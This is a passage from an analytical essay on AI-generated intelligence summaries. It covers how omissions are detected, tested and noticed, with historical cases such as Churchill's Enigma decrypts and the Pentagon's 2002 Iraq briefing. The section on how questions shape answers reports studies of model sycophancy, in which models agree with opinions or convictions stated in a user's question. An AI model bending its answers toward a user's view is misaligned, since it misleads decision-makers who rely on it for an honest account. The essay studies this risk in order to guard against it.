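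Even those figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where nobody has a sound version of the note for comparison. When the judges had to accept or flag a single note, none of the eight was usable. Changing the wording, asking eight times and letting a program rewrite the instructions changed how often the judges raised an alarm but did not make the alarms reliable.

Fox and colleagues had more success when they stopped asking an open question such as "is anything missing?" They built a pipeline in which a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grades their importance, and then checks whether the note includes each one. They also tried a single long prompt that tells a model to list the facts and check them, and gave the model more room to reason.

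| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best judge that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline, flagging any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The two new methods did better on critical omissions, catching 40 and 59 percent of them. But if 100 of an agency's 1,000 summaries had a serious omission, the pipeline, at the overall rates in the table, would flag about 25 of them and about 24 of the other 900. About 8 percent of the summaries it passed would still have a serious omission, compared with 10 percent before the check, so a pass should give an official little reassurance.

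In a smaller test, Fox and colleagues also found that average coverage caught fewer omissions than a rule that flagged any missing critical fact, using the same verdicts. Sound notes covered 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9 percent. With the cutoff set so that both methods raised equally few false alarms, the average caught 7.6 percent of the omissions and the rule caught 20.6 percent.

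Both methods usually failed when a note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only the main statement. The long prompt flagged 4 of 57 such notes, and the pipeline's rule flagged none. Similarly, a brief might leave the order to attack out of its account of the reporting but mention "the alleged order" in its last line. A checker would probably pass the brief, and a hurried leader might miss the order.

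The lead researcher works for Composo, whose own judge was among those tested and did badly on omissions, so the main finding goes against the company's interest. The team's favorable results for its own methods call for more caution, because the physician who confirmed some of the results was one of the researchers. The test also did not let the eight judges reason before answering. Letting one judge do so raised its score on omissions from 57 to 67 percent in the paired comparison, while a simpler version of the pipeline scored 79 percent. Stronger reasoning models may narrow the gap further.

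Lin and colleagues looked for omissions in 25 hospital summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Their program listed ten likely omissions for each summary, and two clinicians reviewed them. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 as meaningful, almost six per summary. But the researchers could not measure how many omissions the program missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each patient. An intelligence agency would most need to know how many were missed, and its sources may be far longer than a patient's records.

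Karkehabadi and colleagues check for omissions by editing the source instead of searching the summary. In the border case, their program would change "orders to attack" to "orders to withdraw" in the report and calculate how much less probable the unchanged summary became. The probability should drop if the summary mentions the order and barely change if it doesn't. In a test on 80 pairs of summaries, the method ranked the summary with the omission as more suspect than the complete one 76 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best alternative. That figure fell to 59 to 62 percent after the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the source. The method also needs someone to choose which fact to test.

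### RAND's test on policy reports

Policy reports resemble intelligence assessments more than patient records do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), a study for the research organization RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues wrote claims about such reports and had AI systems sort them into six categories of truthfulness. The categories were meant to show how the systems handle unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. The systems chose the right category 48 to 54 percent of the time.

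Random guessing among six categories would be right about 17 percent of the time, so the systems did much better than chance. The overall figure also weights all mistakes equally, although mistaking an inference for a direct statement does less harm than accepting an unsupported claim. The RAND test measures faithfulness, because the systems judged claims they were given. It is relevant to completeness only for the matching step, where a checker must decide whether two texts make the same claim.

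A short list of critical claims is easier to check reliably than a long list because matching errors add up. A matcher that judges 95 percent of claims correctly will misjudge two of the 40 border claims on average, but it will judge all four critical claims correctly about 81 percent of the time.

When Abdurahaman and colleagues used AI to write the test claims, they also had to correct much of its output because it struggled with complex claims. A model that splits intelligence reports into claims may have the same trouble. It would probably extract "tents at the northern camp" and might miss "the source did not see the orders himself". The researchers recommend adding claims that draw on several documents, which an assessment of twelve reports would require.

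### Who decides the weights

People and models disagree about which facts are critical. When two advanced models graded the same medical details without guidance, Fox and colleagues found an agreement score of 0.18, barely above chance. With a written rubric the score was 0.66, though that test used different models and a larger set of details. A physician on the team reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had called critical and agreed about one at first, then six after seeing more context. Two clinicians reviewed the omissions in Lin and colleagues' study. At least one of them considered 141 omissions meaningful, but both agreed on only 71 of those.

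Learning weights from past decisions can avoid arguments over them. Lin and colleagues trained their program on 3,500 hospital stays to predict which sentences from the notes a doctor's own summary would reflect. This method is cheap and follows what doctors do. An intelligence agency could do the same with old briefs, but the program would also learn the editors' bad habits. If trained on the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate, for example, it might learn to treat caveats as unimportant.

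*Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts by their general prominence and their relevance to the question, which can conflict. In the border case, nine reports fit an exercise and one mentions an order to attack, so a program that measured prominence by repetition would give the exercise more weight. The order would be more relevant if an official asked about an attack, but not if the official asked about exercises, so whoever words the question partly sets the weights.

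*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (2021) examines AI that prioritizes information for analysts. In it, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris warn that measures that do not match an agency's real priorities obscure how well a system performs. They recommend choosing the measures before building the system and basing them on the likely effects of using it. For a summary, that means asking which missing claims would change a decision.

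Analysts could weight each claim by how well it distinguishes between rival explanations. Tents and firing ranges would count for little, because they fit either an exercise or an attack, while the order to attack would count for a lot. But someone has to list the explanations first, and people who are sure of one theory may not take the others seriously, as happened in Israeli military intelligence in 1973.

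It would be safer to let each agency that contributed to an assessment name two or three claims that every summary must keep. The agencies would choose before anyone saw the summary, so nobody could adjust the list to excuse an omission. The agency that trusted the human source would list the order to attack as one of its claims, and a simple program could check that the summary included it. The limit matters because 18 agencies naming three claims each could produce a list longer than the 40 claims in the reports.

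### Reading a sample of what the filter discarded

Comparing a summary with its sources cannot reveal a report that triage kept from the summarizer. To find those, someone has to read discarded items, and important ones are rare. Suppose a filter discards 99,000 items in a day and three of them matter. The table shows how many a reviewer would have to read, chosen at random, to find at least one of the three:

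| Discarded items read | Share of the total | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3% |
| 9,900 | 10% | 27% |
| 20,400 | 21% | 50% |
| 62,500 | 63% | 95% |

If the reviewer reads 63 percent of the items, each of the three important ones has a 37 percent chance of going unread. The chance that the reviewer reads none of the three is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 percent. Having to read that many items leaves the agency little reason to use the filter.

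The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer recognizes every important item on sight. In the legal tests of triage software, contract lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that an expert called relevant. A reviewer who recognized only two-thirds of the important items would have to read about 95 percent of the pile to have the same 95 percent chance.

Finding no important items in a random sample of what a filter left out is weak evidence that the filter works. If a reviewer reads 1,000 such items and finds nothing important, almost 300 of every 100,000 items left out could still be important, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

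Sampling is more useful for measuring a filter over time than for finding what today's report missed. A team that read 1,000 discarded items every day would find about 11 important ones in a year, enough to estimate that the filter was losing between about 1.5 and 5 important items a day. However, the analysts in the earlier example already read about 1,050 items a day that the filter passes, so the daily sample would almost double their work. A sample of 1,000 a week would find only one or two important items a year, too few to show whether the filter was getting worse.

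### Planted reports, second filters and later events

An agency could plant reports it already knows are important and count how many the filter passes. This takes far less reading. If 95 of 100 planted reports get through, the true pass rate for reports of that kind is probably between 89 and 98 percent. The agency would have to remove every planted report before an analyst acted on it.

Planted test items may differ from real ones. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) notes that human ratings of completeness are scarce, so its researchers made incomplete summaries by deleting sentences from good ones. But deleting a sentence may not remove a fact that also appears elsewhere. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place, and 44 percent of their attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed their checks.

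An alarm threshold that works on planted cases may also fail on real ones. Fox and colleagues' long prompt gave a perfect 10 to at least 90 percent of the sound notes in their test set, so they treated any lower score as an alarm. On notes from commercial products, only 56 percent of those a panel had judged sound scored 10, so the same rule would have raised an alarm on the other 44 percent. An intelligence agency would need to set its threshold using real documents that analysts had already judged sound.

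The best reports to plant in the sources as a test might be real ones that analysts once dismissed and events later confirmed, with the names and places changed so that a model could not recognize them. This would still only test whether summaries include warnings of the kinds of surprise that have happened before.

A backup filter of a different design could help catch kinds of report that nobody thought to plant. Analysts would read only the items that the backup passed and the main filter rejected. No public test of this on intelligence reports appears to exist, but Fox and colleagues' two methods give an idea of the gain. The long prompt alone flagged a note with an omission in 77 of 112 consultations, and adding the pipeline raised that to 84.

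In principle, the overlap between two filters can also be used to estimate how many omissions both miss. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many animals from one catch turn up in the next. The pipeline on its own flagged 59 consultations, and 52 of those were among the 77 flagged by the long prompt. If the two methods' misses were unrelated, the total would be about 87 (77 × 59 ÷ 52), and only about three would have been missed by both. Assuming that every consultation had a note with an omission, both missed 28. The two methods tend to miss the same difficult cases, so an agency relying on the overlap would greatly underestimate how many omissions it had missed.

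Analysts can compare past briefs with later events, which requires no invented test cases. After a coup, for example, they would search the archive for reports that pointed to it and check whether the filter passed them and the brief mentioned them. The agency would have to keep the discarded reports and a record of which version of the software handled them.

Hindsight can distort this comparison, because analysts who know how events turned out can pick out the few accurate reports from the many that pointed the other way. They could reduce the problem by choosing the events in advance, including feared crises that never happened, and having colleagues who don't know the outcomes grade the reports. The sample would still be small. If the briefs had mentioned eight of ten events, the long-run rate at which they mention such events could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent.

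### Testing a model against analytic standards

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* includes a research question from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, who ask how anyone can verify that a model complies with Directive 203's standards of objectivity, independence from political considerations, and traceability to sources. They call the ability to summarize everything the agencies know about a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore", but note that a model can invent sources and give different answers to identical inputs.

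The page offers no answer, but the methods above suggest a separate test for each standard. The last row covers a requirement of the directive that the question does not mention:

| Standard | Possible test | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Split the summary into claims and check each one against the report it cites | Reports that the summary left out |
| Objectivity | Reverse the order of the reports and see whether the conclusion changes | A bias that affects both versions |
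| Political independence | Add a line about the conclusion that the White House prefers and compare the two summaries | Pressure on the analysts who wrote the reports |
| Acknowledging contrary information | Have analysts list the contrary reports first, then count how many the summary mentions | Contrary reports that triage discarded |

A model's answers vary, so one run of each test would prove little. If a model drops the order to attack from one summary in ten, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. The agency would need 29 runs on the same twelve reports for a 95 percent chance of seeing the omission at least once.

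## Letting leaders question the raw reporting: precedents and experiments

An agency can test its summaries without involving the leader, but a leader could also check a brief personally by questioning an AI system that has access to the underlying reports. A president who read that the troops were "likely conducting an exercise" might ask what else the reports could mean and get an answer in seconds, with links to the sources. Presidents already question their briefers, but briefers can answer only from what they have read or can find out later.

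### A record of rejected explanations

The strongest version of the proposal gives leaders the analysts' reasoning as well as the raw reports. In a Cipher Brief essay, practitioners who build intelligence programs argue that a finished assessment loses the most important steps in the analysis, namely the other explanations analysts considered and how they weighed each source's bias. They propose that analysts record these judgments as structured data while making them. Agencies would then deliver a searchable, auditable log instead of a finished text, and officials could question it through a chat system at any time.

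In the border example, the log might show that analysts considered an attack, discounted the human source because he had heard of the orders second-hand, and put the chance of an exercise at 70 percent. A leader who asked about an attack would learn that the judgment depended on the single decision to discount that source. British analysts already keep a referenced version of each product with notes on contradictory information, so the log would extend an existing practice.

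Nobody could revise an entry afterward, so the agency could score it against events. The essay suggests Brier scoring, which squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast that troops are only on exercise scores 0.09 if they go home and 0.49 if they attack. The essay claims only that this would make accuracy measurable, not that analysts would become more accurate.

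The log would still contain only what analysts considered, so it would omit reports discarded in triage and explanations that occurred to nobody. Analysts who expected the president to read their reasoning might also record it more cautiously. The essay recommends letting officials' questions shape analysts' priorities, which carries the same risk of narrowing as the screen that Andrew Marshall proposed in 1970.

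### Churchill's decrypts

From May 1940, codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German air force messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2010) describes how translated summaries and Bletchley's assessments reached Winston Churchill in locked boxes for which only he had the key. He also saw individual messages, such as one in September 1941 about a tanker leaving Benghazi. Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, added summaries in green ink, according to *Reports show fruits of cracking Enigma code* (Ward, 1994). Churchill could therefore compare a summary with the messages it was based on, although Menzies supplied both.

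Direct access to decrypts let Churchill act on details. In May 1941 he drew a commander's attention to one with the note "Presume you realize authoritative character of this information" (Gilbert, 2013). In March 1943 he read a German message blaming a security breach for the loss of a convoy, and at once restricted the use of Enigma decrypts.

Some originals came with an analyst's doubts attached. Churchill received a September 1940 decrypt with a comment from military intelligence that there were "a number of possible reasons for this order" but that it might concern an invasion of Britain.

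The original decrypts covered only part of the war. According to a lecture from King's College London (1992), the Enigma decrypts of spring 1941 still came only from the German air force, and they did not prevent the surprise of Rommel's first offensive in North Africa or the failure of two British attempts to drive him back. A leader who reads intercepted messages directly may forget how many were never intercepted.

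Churchill wanted General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defense of Crete, to read the actual decrypts about a German airborne landing. MI6 sent them but told Freyberg not to act without a second source, to avoid revealing that Britain had broken Enigma. Gilbert writes that Freyberg had no second source, so he could not concentrate his troops at the threatened airfield. Friends of the Intelligence Corps Museum's *SIGINT successes and failures* instead attributes this to Freyberg misreading one message as meaning that an invasion fleet was heading for the island.

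Both explanations could be true, and an analyst at his side might have corrected the second mistake. According to the London lecture, the Germans won but suffered very heavy losses because of the decrypts, while Gilbert sees no way the defenders could have used them.

### The Pentagon's rereading of the Iraq reports

In 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, had staff take a fresh look at reports of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. They used only intelligence the agencies had already collected and drew firmer conclusions from it. Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, interviewed 72 people about this and testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2007 (*Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report*, 2008).

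In July 2002 an analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote a memo titled "Iraq and al Qaeda: Making the Case". A senior DIA analyst responded to its 26 points and disagreed with more than half. Staff then gave versions of a briefing to the defense secretary and to George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. In September they also gave a version to White House officials, without Tenet's knowledge. One slide listed a meeting in Prague between the lead 11 September hijacker and an Iraqi intelligence officer as a "known contact". The agencies considered the Czech report of the meeting unverifiable, and Gimble said later evidence proved that the meeting had not happened.

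The staff's questions did some good. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found in 2004 that policymakers' probing improved the CIA's products, and some analysts said the probing sent them back to the reporting, where they found information they had overlooked. Gimble agreed that analysts had gone back and made adjustments, though he understood these to be minor. The harm came when the staff's own answers went to the White House without the analysts' objections.

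Gimble called the work legal and authorized but "inappropriate", because the products did not clearly show where they departed from the agencies' consensus. The Pentagon's news story, *IG Report* (2007), stressed that the work was legal and authorized. The Office of Senator Carl Levin (2007) stressed that the CIA and DIA had "disavowed any 'mature, symbiotic' relationship" that the briefing had claimed.

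The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007) had responded to a draft of the findings. It argued that every version carried a draft marking, that the recipients already had the agencies' assessments, and that a defense secretary may ask outsiders to critique intelligence. The last point is persuasive, since outsiders can spot an assumption that analysts share. The staff wanted to see how the contacts looked without assuming that secular Baathists and Islamic extremists would never cooperate. But officials who knew the agencies' general view could still take "known contact" for an established fact. Gimble also described the original order as one for "analyzing and establishing links", which assumes there are links to find.

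### What people learn from chat answers

A chat system could save leaders from reading raw reports one by one, but people may understand less from a synthesis. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who researched a topic with a chatbot or a search engine and then wrote advice for a friend. Chatbot users developed shallower knowledge, which Melumad and Yun attribute to their having less need to find and combine sources themselves.

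The gap remained when both groups received identical facts, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators who did not know how the writers had done their research rated the chatbot group's advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, as infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports. The writers had little at stake, because their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. An aide preparing a president for a crisis might read more carefully than they did.

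The results suggest that an aide who reads only the system's answers will understand less than one who opens the reports, but not that questioning the system teaches less than reading a written brief, which is also a synthesis. Similarly, in an earlier experiment described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, people who researched with ChatGPT reported less mental effort, while those who used a search engine seemed to explore in more depth. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a compromise in which people use AI to clarify the problem and suggest search terms, then check the sources themselves.

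### How a question shapes its answer

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, found that overall, people's queries leaned more toward the views they already held when they used chat than when they used a search engine. In the first experiment, 115 people researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay. One group used an ordinary search engine, another a chat system, and a third a chat system that linked to its sources. All three groups drew on the same kind of balanced collection, with 18 documents in favor, 20 against and 9 neutral. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made the bias worse.

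The model may then lean toward the opinion in the question, a tendency called sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions. It posed each question alone, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect opinion, and phrased the opinions in 21 ways. All the models were susceptible, regardless of size. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models agreed more when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and most when users expressed a conviction. This could affect leaders, who often have convictions and may state them in their questions.

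The subject of a question can matter more than the choice of model. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of 500 medical questions, models sided with the user on 16.6 percent of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, and on 1.8 to 5.5 percent in the other categories. The odds of agreement were about 67 times as high for an especially vulnerable question as for an average one, but only 3.2 times as high for an especially agreeable model as for an average one. An agency therefore could not rely on a model's average score and would have to test it on intelligence questions. Grounding, which usually means giving the model source material to answer from, reduced agreement, a result that favors a system that answers from reports.

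The wording of a question is easier to change. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health chats, contrasts asking whether a particular drug will work for a condition with asking which drug would be best. Users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) offer untested tips, such as using neutral wording or asking "What am I overlooking?" That question may also fail in a system that searches by similarity, unless the software rewrites it first, because it contains nothing about troops or borders to match.

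### Trying three questions on the border reports

Suppose the brief has left out the twelfth report, in which a human source describes orders to attack. A leader's question will recover it only if four conditions hold. The question has to occur to the leader, the report has to be in the searchable store, the search has to find it, and the answering system must not repeat the brief's mistake. The table compares a neutral question, a leading one and one that asks for contrary evidence:

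| Condition | "What are the troops at the border doing?" | "They're only exercising, right?" | "What evidence is there of a planned attack?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader thinks to ask | Likely if the brief admits doubt | Likely, because it follows the brief | Unlikely if the brief never mentions an attack |
| The report is in the store; if not, the leader reads: | "An exercise" | "Yes" | "None found" |
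| The search finds it | Probably | Perhaps one time in three | Very probably |
| The system presents it fairly | May treat it as a minor detail | May agree with the leader and play it down | May make one source sound like more |

On the first condition, a confident brief gives the leader little reason to ask anything. If the brief keeps the sentence about low confidence and thin evidence on intentions, the leader has an obvious question to ask. Querying therefore works best as a supplement to a brief that admits its doubts, and does little to make up for a brief that omits them.

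Asking an AI system whether any report contradicts its summary can do the most harm when that report is missing from the system's store. "None found" sounds like the result of a thorough search, much as the silence of Israel's listening devices reassured commanders in 1973. Osiris, the CIA's chatbot, was built for open sources, so it could not find an agent's report however well an official worded the question. Each answer should list the collections that the system searched and those it could not. The agency would also have to keep reports in the store even if triage rejected them.

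The odds in the third row assume that a search selects the ten of the twelve reports that best match the question and passes them to the model. If all twelve match the neutral question equally well, the twelfth has a 10 in 12 chance of being selected. The leading question favors the nine reports about exercises, which leaves one place for the other three. Asking "Which reports do not fit an exercise?" may work no better, because it also contains the word "exercise". A request for contrary evidence works more reliably when it names the alternative, so the leader or an aide has to think of the possibility of an attack before asking.

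The fourth condition fails most easily when the model that wrote the brief also answers the question. If it gave the human source little weight the first time, it may do so again. If the store contains the brief itself, the system could also cite the brief as evidence for its own conclusion. Using a different model and excluding finished products from the search would reduce both problems. The system must also show the reporting officer's note on the source's reliability beside the claim. Without that note, the leader could present one man's claim as a known fact, as the Pentagon's briefing did with the Prague meeting.

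If each condition held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the leader would recover the report about 41 percent of the time. That would still be better than a brief that always omitted it. No public experiment appears to have measured these rates with officials and intelligence reports.

### Protecting sources and saving time

Every extra reader of raw reporting adds a risk to the source. Churchill wanted to read the originals himself, but he wanted fewer other people to see them. In October 1940 he complained of the "vast congregation" studying Enigma material, and within three weeks officials had limited it to 31 recipients. American agencies can mark a report "originator controlled", which means others need approval to pass it on. A chat system that quoted such a report to an aide would be passing it on without that approval.

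The system could withhold names and places and give only a description, such as "one human source, moderately reliable, who heard of the orders second-hand". That would often be enough, but sometimes the fact that makes a report credible is also the one that must stay secret. A source might be credible because he is the commander's driver, and he could die if that became known. The system could then refer the leader to a named officer who is allowed to explain in person. It should at least tell aides with lower clearances that it left something out. But even that could reveal that a secret source exists, so the agency running the source should decide when to tell them.

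Lack of time is a more ordinary obstacle. A president who spends half an hour a day on intelligence will not use it to test different wordings of a question, and the quickest question to type is usually a leading one.

### A staff member with standing questions

A staff member could ask on the leader's behalf, using the same questions every day. For each item in the brief, these might be:

- What is the best evidence for each rival explanation?
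- Which claims depend on one source?
- Which agency disagrees, and why?
- What has come in since the last brief that this item does not mention?

Writing the questions in advance keeps their wording from favoring the day's preferred conclusion. Repeating them also makes changes visible, such as a dissent that is reported on Monday but gone by Thursday. With ten items and four questions each, the staff member would have 40 answers to read, which would take about two hours at three minutes an answer. That leaves time to open only a few of the underlying reports, so the staff member should open those for the items on which a decision depends.

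Fixed questions would miss some surprises, so the staff member would need some time to ask unscripted questions. The job would also create another gatekeeper, like the aides who chose Richard Nixon's morning reading. The Pentagon staff of 2002 used a similar position to argue a case.

Gimble's draft report recommended that a policy office that disagrees with the agencies state their consensus and the basis for its disagreement. The policy office objected that it would have to vet all its work with the agencies. A narrower rule would address much of that objection. The staff member could ask questions freely, but would send any finding that contradicted the brief to the responsible analysts and give the leader their reply alongside it. In an emergency, the leader could see the finding first, marked as unreviewed. In the border case, the leader would read that the system had found a report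 of orders to attack, followed by the analysts' reasons for doubting the source.

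## Where an omission is hardest to notice: theory, and human and machine gatekeepers compared

A leader who can question the raw reporting still needs a reason to do so, and a brief that leaves out a threat gives them none. They still have to judge whether nothing is happening, something is happening that no agency has found out about, or a report exists but never reached them. Economists have worked out when a reader can tell these apart, mostly by studying sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

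### What a reader can infer from silence

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled a salesman who may report or conceal any fact about a product but cannot lie. Suppose furnaces come in ten grades, with 10 the best. A buyer who isn't told the grade might assume the average, 5.5, so every salesman with a 6 or better gains by revealing it. The undisclosed furnaces are then grades 1 to 5, which average 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 disclose theirs too. This continues until only grade 1 is undisclosed. The buyer therefore does best to assume that a salesman withholds only very bad news, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

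Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure is free and the buyer can detect withholding. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its earnings. In his model, shareholders cannot be sure the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), several later models share this feature, and full disclosure fails in all of them because the sender cannot prove a lack of evidence.

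A leader whose brief doesn't mention a possible attack is in the position of Dye's shareholders. Suppose the leader puts the chance of an attack across the border at 10 percent, and the agency has an 80 percent chance of obtaining conclusive evidence either way. Suppose also that the agency reports proof that no attack is coming but hides proof that one is. Silence should then raise the leader's estimate to 36 percent, or to 69 percent if the agency had a 95 percent chance of obtaining evidence. If it always obtained evidence, silence would prove that an attack was coming, which is Milgrom's result. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the general point that silence is more likely to reflect concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed.

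Someone buying one furnace can assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out, but a leader who read a dozen-page brief that way could not govern, because the brief leaves out nearly everything in the world.

Secrecy also gives honest people a reason to withhold information. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, study senders whose cost of disclosing is known only to them. An agency that holds back an agent's report to protect him is one such sender. In their model, these costs need not prevent full disclosure, but the receiver often cannot tell whether silence reflects a high cost or bad news.

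A missing date can carry information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models senders who hold accurate observations of different ages and can pay to certify how old theirs are. Only those with fresh observations do. By the same logic, an experienced reader could infer that an undated satellite image in a brief is old. That inference works only while people leave dates out for a reason, so the reader can no longer rely on it if an AI model drops some dates at random when shortening a text.

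### The arithmetic of a silent brief

Intelligence seldom includes proof that a threat does not exist, so a simpler calculation is closer to what a leader faces. Suppose again that the threat has a 10 percent chance of being real. If it is real, a report of it exists 80 percent of the time, and if it is not, no report exists. In 1,000 such cases there are 100 real threats, and the agencies have reports on 80 of them. The table shows what happens when gatekeepers lose some of those reports by accident:

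| Reports lost on the way up | Real threats the leader hears about | Cases in which the brief is silent | Real threats among the silent cases | Chance of a threat, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 56 | 944 | 44 | 4.7% |
| 60% | 32 | 968 | 68 | 7.0% |
| All | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If gatekeepers lose 30 percent of reports, a leader who assumes that every report gets through will put the chance of an attack at one in 46 when it is really one in 21. If a precaution is worth taking whenever that chance is above 3 percent, this leader will wrongly skip it. Allowing for some false reports barely changes the figures. If one case in ten without a threat produced a false report, and gatekeepers lost true and false reports at the same rate, the chances would be 2.4 and 5.0 percent.

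Not knowing the loss rate is less harmful than never considering it and so assuming it is zero. A leader who thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or 60 percent should use the average, 30 percent, which gives 4.7 percent.

More reports help only if gatekeepers lose them for unrelated reasons. Suppose that every real threat that generates any reports generates five. If gatekeepers lose each report at random 30 percent of the time, at least one nearly always gets through, and silence again lowers the chance of a threat to 2.2 percent. If they instead have a 30 percent chance of dismissing all five for the same reason, such as a theory that this enemy never attacks, the figure goes back up to 4.7 percent.

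Nobody in these examples intends to deceive. The economic models assume a sender who wants to look as good as possible, but the calculation depends only on how many reports go missing.

People tend to infer too little from silence. In the laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not skeptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. In an earlier version of the study, receivers made better inferences when the researchers told them how often senders disclosed at each level of quality.

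An agency could do the same for a leader by printing its filter's estimated loss rate beside an item, or beside the statement that nothing has come in on a subject. The rate would be more useful to a leader than to laboratory participants, who can learn from each of many rounds, because a leader may get feedback on an omission only once in a career, after an attack. But an agency can estimate the rate only for the kinds of report it knows to test, and filters are most likely to miss unfamiliar kinds.

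### When somebody notices

It seems that a reader can notice an omission only if they expect information of that kind, have another route to it, or see a gap in the text. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a salesman whose chart gives a lower lifetime cost for one furnace. A buyer who expects every furnace to have such a figure can ask for the others. Another buyer might have a neighbor who owns a rival model, and a third might see a blank row in the chart.

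The claim should cover only omissions that somebody notices in time. A surprise attack can reveal a missing warning even to a leader who expected nothing, had no other source and saw no gap, but by then the warning is useless.

A random check of discarded reports is a harder case. The reviewer may find the order to attack without expecting it or being led to it by a gap in the brief, because he is reading the discarded reports themselves. This method is inefficient, since even a large sample will usually miss the few reports that matter. A dissenting agency that reads the final assessment and complains is a similar case, because it could tell the leader about an omission he hadn't noticed.

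Readers can also notice a contradiction. If a brief called troop movements an exercise but mentioned that allied embassies were sending families home, a careful reader would ask why. The reader could notice this gap in the reasoning without having expected any particular report.

So the claim still holds, partly because "another route" is a broad category. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Israel's chief of staff expected the listening devices to pick something up and asked about them, but came away wrongly believing they were on. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies had each patient's message in front of them and still missed two-thirds of the errors.

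### Ranking the stages

The three conditions give a rough order for the places where the twelfth border report, or the doubt it raises, could drop out. The table starts with the hardest loss to notice:

| Where the loss happens | Does the leader expect the item? | Who else could notice? | Is there a gap in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage discards the report | No | The officer who sent it, if anyone tells him what became of it | No |
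| A merged draft drops the dissent | Only if he knows that the agencies disagreed | The dissenting agency, if it receives the final text | Not in a fluent draft |
| A shorter version drops a caveat | Yes for a confidence level, no for an unusual doubt | Anyone who has the full assessment | Sometimes |
| The briefer leaves the item out of the oral briefing | Often | Anyone who read the written brief | No, but the written brief includes the item |

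Triage comes first because the analyst, the reviewers and the dissenting agency all work from what the filter passed.

A merged draft is easier to check, because at least one agency knows what it wrote. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models the leader's difficulty, with a sender who can drop any part of a data set and a receiver who does not know how much data the sender had. Nine reports that agree on an exercise look like a complete set to someone who does not know about the other three. A line such as "This item reflects nine of twelve reports" would reveal the omission. A similar line would help little with triage, because a leader who reads that a filter discarded 98,950 of 100,000 items cannot tell whether that is a problem.

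Some missing caveats are easier to notice than others. American standards require a confidence statement, so a regular reader should notice when it is missing. But nobody expects the sentence "He did not see the orders himself", so a leader would overlook its omission as easily as that of a dissent.

An item left out of an oral briefing is easiest to recover, as long as the leader or a colleague reads the document. Often that has not happened. Nixon may never have seen most of the items in the CIA's brief, and Donald Trump's second administration cut the number of readers who could have alerted him to an omission. If a leader only listens and few colleagues receive the document, an omission from the briefing could be as hard to notice as one from a merged draft.

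The table is ordered by how hard an omission is to detect, not by how much harm it does. Most of what triage discards should be discarded, while a caveat missing from the headline judgment misleads leaders about something they are certain to read. But agencies already use software most heavily for sorting and translation, which are at the top of the table, and officials' public assurances about human review mostly concern drafts and decisions. If those assurances hold, people will check most carefully where omissions are easier to find.

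### Delegation to people and to machines

A definition of intelligence from the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, is useful for comparing human and machine gatekeepers. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin defines intelligence as a delegation by decision-makers "of their senses and sense-making". A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so the agencies collect what he would have seen and heard and interpret it for him.

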